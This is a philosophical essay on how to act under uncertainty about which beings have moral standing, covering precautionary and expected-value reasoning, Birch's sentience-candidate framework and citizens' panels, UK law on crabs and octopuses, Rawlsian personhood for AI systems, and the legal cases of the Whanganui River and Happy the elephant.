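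The precautionary principle has trouble with choices between animals that differ in how likely they are to be sentient. Suppose a gardener finds a frog drowning in one bucket and two snails in another, and has time to empty only one. He is 90 per cent sure that frogs can suffer, and thinks that a snail would suffer as much as a frog if it could suffer at all. If the principle requires him to treat all three animals as sentient, he should save the two snails, although the frog is much more likely to be suffering.

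The expected value principle gives the sensible answer, since the frog counts for 0.9 and the two snails for 0.2 together. But this assumes that a snail would suffer as much as a frog, and the gardener has almost no evidence for that. The principle also fits poorly with rights. If sentient beings have a right not to be tortured, a one in ten chance that a snail is sentient doesn't give it a tenth of a right, and it is unclear what respecting a tenth of a right would involve.

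Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. He thinks that either would make morality more demanding than we thought and leave us clueless more often. Different purposes may call for different rules. Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, recommends precautionary approaches for giving animals basic protections, such as a ban on torturing snails for fun. We can decide whether to support such a ban without comparing snails with frogs.

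### Why exclusion might be the worse mistake

Many defenders of caution rely on an asymmetry between the two errors. Danaher sets out the general form of their argument, which goes roughly as follows when we apply it to snails:

1. We must treat snails either as having moral standing or as lacking it, and we don't know which they do.
2. If they have it, treating them as lacking it is a serious wrong.
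3. If they lack it, treating them as having it costs little.
4. When we are unsure, we should choose the option with the lower expected moral cost.
5. So we should treat snails as having moral standing.

Sebo supports the second premise by saying that it is worse to treat someone as an object than to treat something as a subject. This is plausible if we consider only the effects on the snail, since salting a sentient snail harms it and carrying a non-sentient one to a hedge doesn't. But wrongly treating something as a subject can harm others. If a hospital refuses to kill a chimera that has no moral standing, a patient who needs its kidney may die.

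The third premise is therefore true in some cases and false in others. It is plausible for a few snails on a lettuce, but much harder to believe for abortion, to which the philosopher Dan Moller has applied this kind of argument. If a fetus has no standing, a woman who carries an unwanted pregnancy to term for its sake has given up a great deal for nothing.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on how likely the being is to have standing. Suppose there is a minute chance that stones suffer when people step on them. Moller would ignore a risk that small. Danaher suggests we may not need a special exemption for tiny risks, because what people would lose by never stepping on stones could outweigh the risk.

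The table gives invented figures for how much worse each mistake is than treating the being correctly. The chance that the snail has standing is 0.1, and so is the chance that the chimera has full moral status.

| Case | Cost of wrongful exclusion | Cost of wrongful inclusion | Expected cost of excluding | Expected cost of including | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snail on a lettuce | 50 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | Include |
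| Chimera whose kidney is a patient's only hope | 500 | 100 | 50 | 90 | Exclude |
| Chimera, when the patient can wait for a human donor | 500 | 20 | 50 | 18 | Include |

Even when wrongful exclusion is the worse mistake, caution doesn't always favour inclusion. In the second row, wrongful exclusion is five times as bad as wrongful inclusion, but excluding the chimera is still the better choice. When the chance of standing is one in ten, wrongful exclusion has to be more than nine times as bad before caution favours inclusion. When the chance is one in a thousand, it has to be more than 999 times as bad.

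The third row shows why alternatives matter. Koplin and Wilkinson consider a rule on which we may risk seriously harming beings of full moral status only if we cannot get the same benefit without that risk. The rule might permit farming chimeras during an organ shortage, but it would rule out farming pigs for food if people can eat well without them. Many people who believe in rights would reject the calculation in the second row anyway. They think we may not kill one innocent person to save another, and they may be unwilling to take a 10 per cent risk of doing so.

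### Danaher's case against including too much

Danaher thinks wrongful inclusion may be the greater risk when the beings are artificial. If people gave a robot a right to life that it didn't deserve, they would spend time, attention and resources on it that real people needed. One reply is that caring about robots might make us more caring in general, just as parents often say that a second child increases their love rather than dividing it. Danaher would like to believe this, but he points out that caring more doesn't give people more time.

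He also cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, who asked roughly a thousand Americans to place various people, animals and parts of nature closer to or further from the centre of their moral concern. About a third placed animals and nature ahead of marginalised or stigmatised people. People who favoured nature showed the same total amount of concern as people who favoured humans, which suggests that giving more concern to some leaves less for others.

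This is fairly weak evidence that including animals harms people, as Danaher partly concedes. The sample wasn't representative, and he wants to see the study repeated. The study also compared different people rather than following people as their concern for animals grew. Those who ranked a rainforest above a stigmatised group may have cared little about that group to begin with. The rankings also don't show how people spend their time or money.

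Danaher's second argument is that we can avoid wrongly excluding artificial beings by not making any that might have moral standing. He contrasts them with animals, which he says exist or would go on existing whatever we choose. That is true of wild snails but not of most pigs, which exist because farmers breed them. If not making robots is a good way to avoid wronging them, then not breeding pigs is a good way to avoid wronging pigs, and it would also avoid the risks of including them.

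His conclusion is only about granting a high moral status, close to a human's, and he says the argument is much less persuasive for a very low status. So he could accept that we should avoid pointless cruelty to a robot of doubtful standing, as long as we didn't have to let a person die for the robot's sake.

### When half measures don't help

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza worry about beings whose claim to full rights is debatable, such as robots that some well-informed people think deserve the same rights as humans and others think deserve no more than a toaster. If we deny robots these rights and the first group is correct, switching one off may be as bad as murder, and owning one as bad as slavery. If we grant the rights and the second group is correct, a firefighter who saves two robots instead of a child lets the child die for machines that deserve no rights.

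A compromise would be to give each robot half the weight of a human. If the robots are our equals, we would still be treating them as an inferior class. If they have no more moral standing than toasters, the firefighter would still have to leave the child to save three of them. The compromise may be less bad on average than either extreme, but it guarantees a serious mistake whichever group is right.

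Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend making only artificial systems that clearly lack serious moral standing or clearly have it, and treating them accordingly. Danaher finds the prediction of catastrophe too fatalistic but agrees that it gives us a reason to make fewer beings whose standing is unclear, though he doubts that anyone can stop everyone who wants to make them. Keeping human cells out of a chimera's brain is a similar policy, but it doesn't avoid the dispute, because informed people also disagree about the moral standing of an ordinary pig. These policies also don't help with a being that already exists, such as a patient with severe brain damage whose doctors can't tell whether he is conscious.

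### Paying attention without a number

Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, agree that uncertainty about sentience sometimes gives us reason to take precautions. They give the example of Jeffrey Lockwood, an entomologist who made his students anaesthetise insects with cold or carbon dioxide before dissecting them, which took only a few minutes. Most choices are less simple. If farmers stopped killing insects to protect their crops, the insect population might change in ways that led to more suffering. Money spent on insects could instead go to animals that are clearly sentient. Knutsson and Munthe call such drawbacks the "price of precaution". They conclude that when the drawbacks are large, arguments for taking precautions on behalf of beings that may not be sentient are often unconvincing.

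They argue that if there are good scientific reasons to think an animal may be able to suffer, a decent person would be disposed to notice it and consider its possible interests. There are such reasons for some fish and invertebrates, and people often affect these animals, so a decent person would pay attention to them. She wouldn't first need to estimate how likely it is that a snail feels pain, just as a considerate guest who hears a baby's cot creak next door lowers her voice without estimating the chance that the baby is awake.

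Knutsson and Munthe leave open whether a person with the virtue of precaution would stop walking in the woods to avoid treading on insects. They admit that their approach gives less guidance about particular actions and offer it as an addition to rules for action. It explains what is wrong with someone who salts snails without a thought, even if the snails turn out to feel nothing. It is less helpful to a farmer who has thought hard about the insects in his field and still has to decide whether to spray.

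Probability is also hard to leave out altogether. Knutsson and Munthe mention an analysis of caution as a virtue between rashness and over-caution. Someone who apologised to every pebble she stepped on would be over-cautious, and the obvious explanation is that pebbles are so unlikely to feel anything. If Danaher is right that moral concern is limited, caution may also take attention away from others. A woman who notices every snail on her way to work, for example, may notice less about the people she passes.

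### Cautious about what?

Nearly all these proposals begin from doubt about whether a being is sentient. *Ethics without sentience* summarises the work of the philosopher François Kammerer, who thinks there is a deeper problem with using sentience as the criterion at all, which precautionary rules about who is sentient don't address. Knutsson and Munthe say they assume sentience matters. They distinguish the virtue they propose from respect for life, which the biologist Shelley Adamo gives as a reason to handle insects carefully whether or not they feel pain.

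A follower of Goodpaster may ask why we should give snails the benefit of the doubt and not grass. If we answer that sentience is more likely than life to be the criterion, we are already relying on credences in the rival criteria. If we answer that grass can't be harmed in a way that matters, we have assumed that Goodpaster is wrong. So we might try to avoid harming anything that has standing under any of the criteria.

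Precautions for different beings can then conflict. Knutsson and Munthe report that Brian Tomasik has recommended replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. Someone worried about insect suffering may think this is the safe choice, but someone who thinks plants have standing will object that it destroys thousands of living things. If both risks are serious enough for a precautionary rule to apply, the rule seems to forbid both keeping the lawn and replacing it.

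Koplin and Wilkinson discuss this objection to precautionary principles in general and reply that one can limit such a principle to threats of a certain size and probability, or require precautions proportionate to the threat. This works well enough when everyone agrees what the threat is. But Tomasik and a follower of Goodpaster would give very different figures for how bad it is to dig up a lawn, so they could accept the same principle and disagree about what it requires.

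Sebo describes a view on which only wholes such as species and ecosystems have standing, and an individual animal matters roughly as a cell does to a body. Suppose a warden on a small island finds that goats are eating the last of its native forest. If sentience is the criterion, shooting the goats risks seriously wronging each of them. But if only wholes have standing, protecting the goats for their own sake wrongly includes them and risks destroying the forest, the only being there that has standing.

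Some precautions avoid these conflicts. Goodpaster, Singer and a defender of ecosystems could all approve of chilling an insect before a student dissects it, because it takes so little effort and damages nothing that any of them values. The warden has no such option if she can't move the goats or fence them in. She must decide how much weight to give each criterion before she can say whether shooting or sparing them would be the cautious choice.

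## Public rules for people who disagree about criteria

The warden can decide for herself how to weigh the goats against the forest, but her successor and the taxpayers who fund the job may disagree with her. A society needs rules that everyone will follow, including people who disagree about why the rules are right. The restaurants' agreement to stun their crabs was such a rule, since one cook signed it for the crabs' sake and another signed it to keep his customers.

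### One ban and several reasons

Suppose a parliament is voting on a law against torturing dogs. A utilitarian supports it because the dog's pain counts. A strict Kantian thinks nobody owes a dog anything, but she supports it because people who torture dogs weaken the sympathy they need in dealing with other people. A Christian supports it because he believes God put animals in human care. They can all vote for the law without first settling their disagreement.

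Jonathan Birch gives a much older example in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). (He is a philosopher of biology, not the Thomas Birch who proposed universal consideration.) The book of Exodus says that if you see your enemy's donkey lying under its burden, you must help raise it. The rabbis of the Talmud debated whether the duty to prevent animal suffering rests on this verse of scripture or on rabbinic decree. Both sides agreed that people have the duty, and the Talmud leaves the duty's source unresolved.

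The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement of this kind *incompletely theorised*. People settle on a particular result or a fairly specific rule without agreeing on a general theory that would explain it. In his example, some people want to protect endangered species because they think we have obligations to the species themselves, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people share an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone condemns cruelty, for instance, but people disagree about whether boiling a lobster is cruel.

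John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus* is more ambitious. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a society could be just and stable when its citizens will always disagree about religion and morality. He proposed that they share a conception of justice that doesn't depend on any of their wider doctrines, but that each can support for reasons within their own. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that people keep only while it suits them. The cook who stuns crabs to please his customers is keeping a truce, and he will stop when they stop caring. The Kantian would support the dog law even if it were unpopular, because she has a moral reason for it. Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a society, but the distinction also applies to laws on dogs.

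People's reasons for a rule still matter, because they affect how far each person will extend it. Birch imagines a chief executive who emails his farmers telling them to keep more chickens in the same space. The utilitarian will object to what this does to the birds. But sending an email may not weaken the executive's sympathies, in which case the Kantian's reason for banning torture gives her no objection. They agree that torturing dogs should be banned, but could vote on opposite sides of a law about poultry farms, which affects far more animals.

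### Jonathan Birch's framework

Birch starts from the duty to avoid causing *gratuitous* suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally, recklessly or negligently. He thinks every reasonable view supports this duty. Suffering is gratuitous if nobody could reasonably defend the activity that causes it, such as torturing an animal for fun, or if the activity is defensible but people don't take proportionate precautions. Others have proposed that we should reduce animals' suffering as far as reasonably possible, but Birch thinks this asks for more than people have agreed to. For example, it is reasonably possible to give up driving, which would spare the animals that cars hit, but there is no consensus that we ought to.

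The duty is hard to apply when nobody knows whether a being is sentient. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking instead whether it is a *sentience candidate*, an *investigation priority* or neither. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this standard, but more research might change that, and humans affect it in ways that may matter.

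For this standard, Birch groups the scientific theories he thinks deserve to be taken seriously into five families, rather than setting a numerical threshold like Sebo's one in a thousand. The narrowest says that sentience requires parts of the brain that only primates have. The widest allows any mechanism that does the work of the vertebrate midbrain, which might include part of an insect's brain. Scientists need to agree only that each family has enough evidence behind it to matter in practice, not on which one is right. A patient whose whole brain has died is not sentient according to any of the five, so doctors can remove a registered donor's organs without worrying about causing pain. Birch doesn't count a being as a candidate merely because nobody can rule out its sentience, since that standard would exclude nothing.

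If a being is a candidate, it is reckless or negligent to put it at risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Birch doesn't want experts to decide which precautions are proportionate. When scientific advisers urged the British government to close schools in March 2020, they implicitly judged that keeping hospitals from running out of intensive care beds was worth the harm to children. They may have been right, but their knowledge of epidemics gave them no special authority to make that judgment. Birch calls this the "tyranny of expert values", and he thinks that leaving such judgments to professional ethicists would be no better.

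He proposes citizens' panels instead. At least 150 people, selected at random so as to resemble the population, would hear evidence together, discuss it in groups of 10 to 25, and vote. They would put each possible policy through four tests:

- *Permissibility in principle*: the policy violates no absolute human right and doesn't depart too far from values that people share.
- *Adequacy*: it reduces the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible policy can.
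- *Reasonable necessity*: it imposes no harms or costs beyond those needed for adequacy.
- *Consistency*: it fits with how society treats comparable risks, or there is a good reason for the difference.

The panel would advise, and elected representatives would make the law. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people shouldn't have to defer to a panel whose discussions they took no part in. In her example, a panel becomes convinced that the law should require everyone to be vegan, while most people outside the panel remain unconvinced. Birch agrees that a panel shouldn't decide anything so radical. He wants panels to work out what an agreed duty requires, and would hold a referendum if a panel's advice conflicted with an elected government's central policies.

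### Crabs and octopuses in British law

In 2021 the British government introduced a bill to recognise animals as sentient, which at first covered only vertebrates. It also commissioned a team led by Birch to review the evidence on cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, prawns and their relatives). The team examined more than 300 studies using eight criteria, such as whether an animal's pain receptors connect to parts of the brain that integrate information, and whether it weighs avoiding injury against getting something it wants. They found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. The government then amended the bill, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 also covers all cephalopods and decapods.

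The Act covers more decapods than Birch later classified as sentience candidates. In *The Edge of Sentience*, he counts adult crabs and lobsters as candidates, but treats one suborder of decapods, which includes many farmed prawns, only as an investigation priority. The Act's rule is easier for officials to use because they don't need to know which suborder a prawn belongs to.

The Act set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm animals' welfare, and it requires ministers to respond to Parliament. This roughly matches the part of Birch's framework that requires people to consider precautions. The Act didn't make it an offence to boil a crab alive. It also doesn't say which precautions would be proportionate, and no citizens' panel of the kind Birch describes decided that.

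Suppose a panel now considered three policies: letting cooks boil crabs alive, requiring them to stun crabs first, and banning the sale of crabs. All three might pass the first test. The panel would probably find the first policy inadequate, because it does nothing about the risk of a painful death. If they thought stunning reduced that risk to an acceptable level, the ban would fail the third test, because it would put people out of work unnecessarily. They would then check whether requiring stunning was consistent with other rules, and might note that slaughterhouses already stun pigs.

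Birch thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling sentience candidates alive without stunning them. He would also ban octopus farming, because farmers are very unlikely to be able to meet reasonable standards of welfare. He offers both bans as proposals for a panel to debate. A vegan on the panel could accept every step of the procedure and still vote to ban the sale of crabs, because she thinks no avoidable risk to them is acceptable. A fisherman could accept the same steps and vote against restricting how crabs are cooked.

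The initial agreement therefore guides the result less than it may seem to. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues point out in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that people widely accept that we shouldn't take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but what this means in practice depends on what counts as excessive. Birch could reply that a principle with more content would lose some of its supporters. He is probably right, and the procedure still rules out ignoring the crabs altogether.

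*Sentience and society*, a commentary on the book, makes a different criticism, that the framework doesn't sufficiently account for non-epistemic values in science (values that don't concern finding the truth). A biologist who thinks it would be terrible to boil millions of sentient crabs may settle for weaker evidence than one who worries about ruining fishing villages. If scientists decide that the evidence on some animal is too weak to make it a candidate, no panel ever considers what precautions would be proportionate. Birch acknowledges that calling a being a candidate is partly a value judgement. To avoid the tyranny of expert values, the public would therefore need some say in how much evidence is enough.

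### Whether starting from sentience takes a side

A follower of Goodpaster can accept Birch's duty, because it doesn't limit standing to sentient beings. Anyone who thinks they also owe something to trees can still argue for that. Karl can accept the duty too, for the Kantian's reason.

But the framework does favour sentience in deciding which beings to consider. In the dispute over replacing lawns with gravel, concern for the insects could trigger a discussion of precautions, because Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, but concern for the grass could not, however many people shared it.

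Birch argues that the dispute with people like Goodpaster is smaller than it looks. A vet deciding whether to give an infected dog an antibiotic shouldn't consider how many bacteria it will kill. He concludes that any reasonable view must put even the smallest interest of a sentient being above the gravest interests of any number of microorganisms that feel nothing. His argument is convincing for bacteria but less so for other living things. If felling an ancient forest would spare one squirrel a moment's discomfort and affect no other animal, a follower of Goodpaster can reasonably refuse to fell it.

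Birch's own view of moral standing is also wider than his framework. He thinks a being can have standing only if it is conscious and registers in its experience whether its interests are being served. Most animals would do this by feeling good or bad, but a Vulcan could do it by reflecting on its goals and endorsing them. Vulcans would therefore have standing on his view, although they can't be sentience candidates. He thinks this gap probably makes little difference at present but might matter if someone built an AI system that resembled a Vulcan.

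### Rawls's conception of the person

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) expect the dispute about whether machines can feel to go on indefinitely. They therefore propose a different starting point for AI systems, Rawls's *political conception of the person*, which he designed for people who disagree about such things. On this conception, what matters is having two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, roughly a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

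Rawls held that having both moral powers is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice, because he saw society as a fair system of cooperation. People need a sense of justice to be trusted to keep to fair terms, and a conception of the good to have anything to gain by cooperating.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. The hardest part of the first power is acting *from* principles of justice and not just in line with them, which seems to require some inner commitment. They think Rawls was concerned with reliability and wanted to exclude people who obey fair rules only until they can gain by breaking them. A system that felt nothing could still be disposed to keep the rules whether it was in the majority or the minority, and researchers could test this more thoroughly than they can with a human.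 The second power requires a conception of the good, but that conception doesn't have to be about feelings. An artist may live for her work and not care whether she is happy, and Rawls couldn't deny that she has a conception of the good.

If Mogensen is right about Artemis, a system that feels nothing has no good of its own to form a conception of. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply to this kind of objection that a political conception mustn't take sides between theories of welfare. Excluding the system may rely on a controversial theory, but including it may too, because the theories on which it has a welfare are just as disputed. If society gave it an equal claim to votes and money, citizens who reasonably believed that nothing could be good for it would have to share theirs with it.

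They don't think any current AI system has the two powers, or that future systems will develop them unless people design them to. They see four options if someone does build such a system.

| Option | What society would do | Their main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | Add sentience to the political conception, so that the system isn't a person | It builds a disputed doctrine into a conception meant to avoid such doctrines |
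| Reject | Give up the political conception and adopt another account of persons | It imposes a doctrine that citizens could reasonably reject |
| Extend | Count the system as a person on the same terms as humans | It ignores large differences between such systems and humans |
| Rethink | Count it as a person, but work out afresh what persons owe one another | None that they find decisive |

They tentatively prefer the fourth. Like the third, it keeps a conception that people with different doctrines can share, but it doesn't require identical treatment. They point out that artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to keep existing, and why they cooperate. For example, if a system could make a thousand copies of itself overnight, giving each copy a vote might let it win a local election. The fourth option lets people recognise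 the system's claims without accepting that result.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also conclude that such a system would share our moral status, but that is harder to derive from a *political* conception. Rawls wanted to avoid the question of what ultimately makes people matter. A citizen could therefore agree to treat the system as a political equal and still believe that it doesn't matter for its own sake, much as she might accept a company's right to sue without believing that the company matters in itself.

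The conception also leaves out most of the beings whose standing people dispute, such as crabs, which have neither moral power. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls didn't mean to explain the moral standing of animals. He thought that animals have interests and that people owe them compassion and humanity, but not justice. A cook can't work out from this whether compassion requires her to stun a crab. Rawls had earlier included beings with the potential for moral personality, which would cover babies but not every severely impaired adult.

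A society could adopt both proposals, since one gives minimum protection to beings that may suffer and the other determines who is an equal citizen. Pigs would get the protection, Artemis might get equal citizenship if she had a sense of justice, and trees would get neither.

### A river and an elephant

Legislatures and courts have to give some beings a legal status before philosophers agree about their moral standing. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, with rights, duties and liabilities. The Act describes it as a living whole that runs from the mountains to the sea. Two people act on its behalf, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the Crown.

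The law settled a claim that Whanganui Māori, many of whom regard the river as an ancestor, had pursued since the nineteenth century. A member of parliament who thought the river was only water could still vote for the law because the Crown had broken its promises to the people who live there. This makes the law a good example of an incompletely theorised agreement. If a factory poisons the river, the river's representatives can go to court without first proving that a river can be wronged.

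Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo in New York, had no such law to rely on. In 2006 researchers reported that she seemed to recognise herself in a mirror. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, later asked the courts for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention. The state's highest court refused, five to two, in June 2022. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care and compassion, but held that the writ protects the liberty of human beings and that the legislature should decide on so large a change. Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented, pointed out that courts had once used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

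The river is a legal person and Happy was not, even though an elephant is sentient, conscious and the subject of a life, and most people would say the river is none of these. New Zealand's parliament was settling a historical grievance, and the New York court was deciding who could use a particular legal remedy. The decisions don't contradict each other, because neither was about which of the two matters more for its own sake. Someone who thinks Happy had full moral status can accept that the judges read the law correctly and still conclude that the law should change.

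### Those with no voice in the agreement

The most serious objection to settling the matter by agreement is that the beings whose standing is in doubt take no part in it. The dog had no say in the law that the utilitarian, the Kantian and the Christian voted on. If a country's slave owners had agreed, each for his own moral reasons, to ban only the worst floggings, they would have had something like an overlapping consensus, but it would not have shown that their treatment of slaves was acceptable.

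Birch observes that political parties have a strong incentive to favour people who can vote, and he would let a citizens' panel add members to speak for those who can't vote. For patients who don't respond after a brain injury, these might be relatives, or people who have recovered from the same condition. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers assumed that she was unconscious and never told her about her feeding tube. When she could communicate again, she wrote that having her mouth suctioned had frightened her, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. She could tell a panel what the doctors had got wrong, but a panel considering whether crabs may be boiled alive would have no such witness.

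Someone else can speak for the crab, but they must decide what to ask for. One representative might want a quicker death for crabs, and another might want an end to crab fishing. At Valladolid, Las Casas defended the Indians better than anyone else there, but he also wanted to convert them to Christianity, and no Indians were present to say whether they wanted that.

An all-human panel may also decide to add no one. Birch accepts this, because he wants the public to have confidence in the result and thinks people must choose to widen their concern. But in deciding whether to add anyone, the panel has to answer part of the question it was supposed to avoid. Nora would give the crabs a representative, a follower of Goodpaster would give one to the seaweed as well, and Karl might think neither needs one.

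Birch wants panels to review their decisions regularly and whenever important new evidence appears. This gives the crabs some protection if the panel has underestimated how much they feel. It protects the seaweed less, because members who think only feeling matters already know that seaweed is alive.
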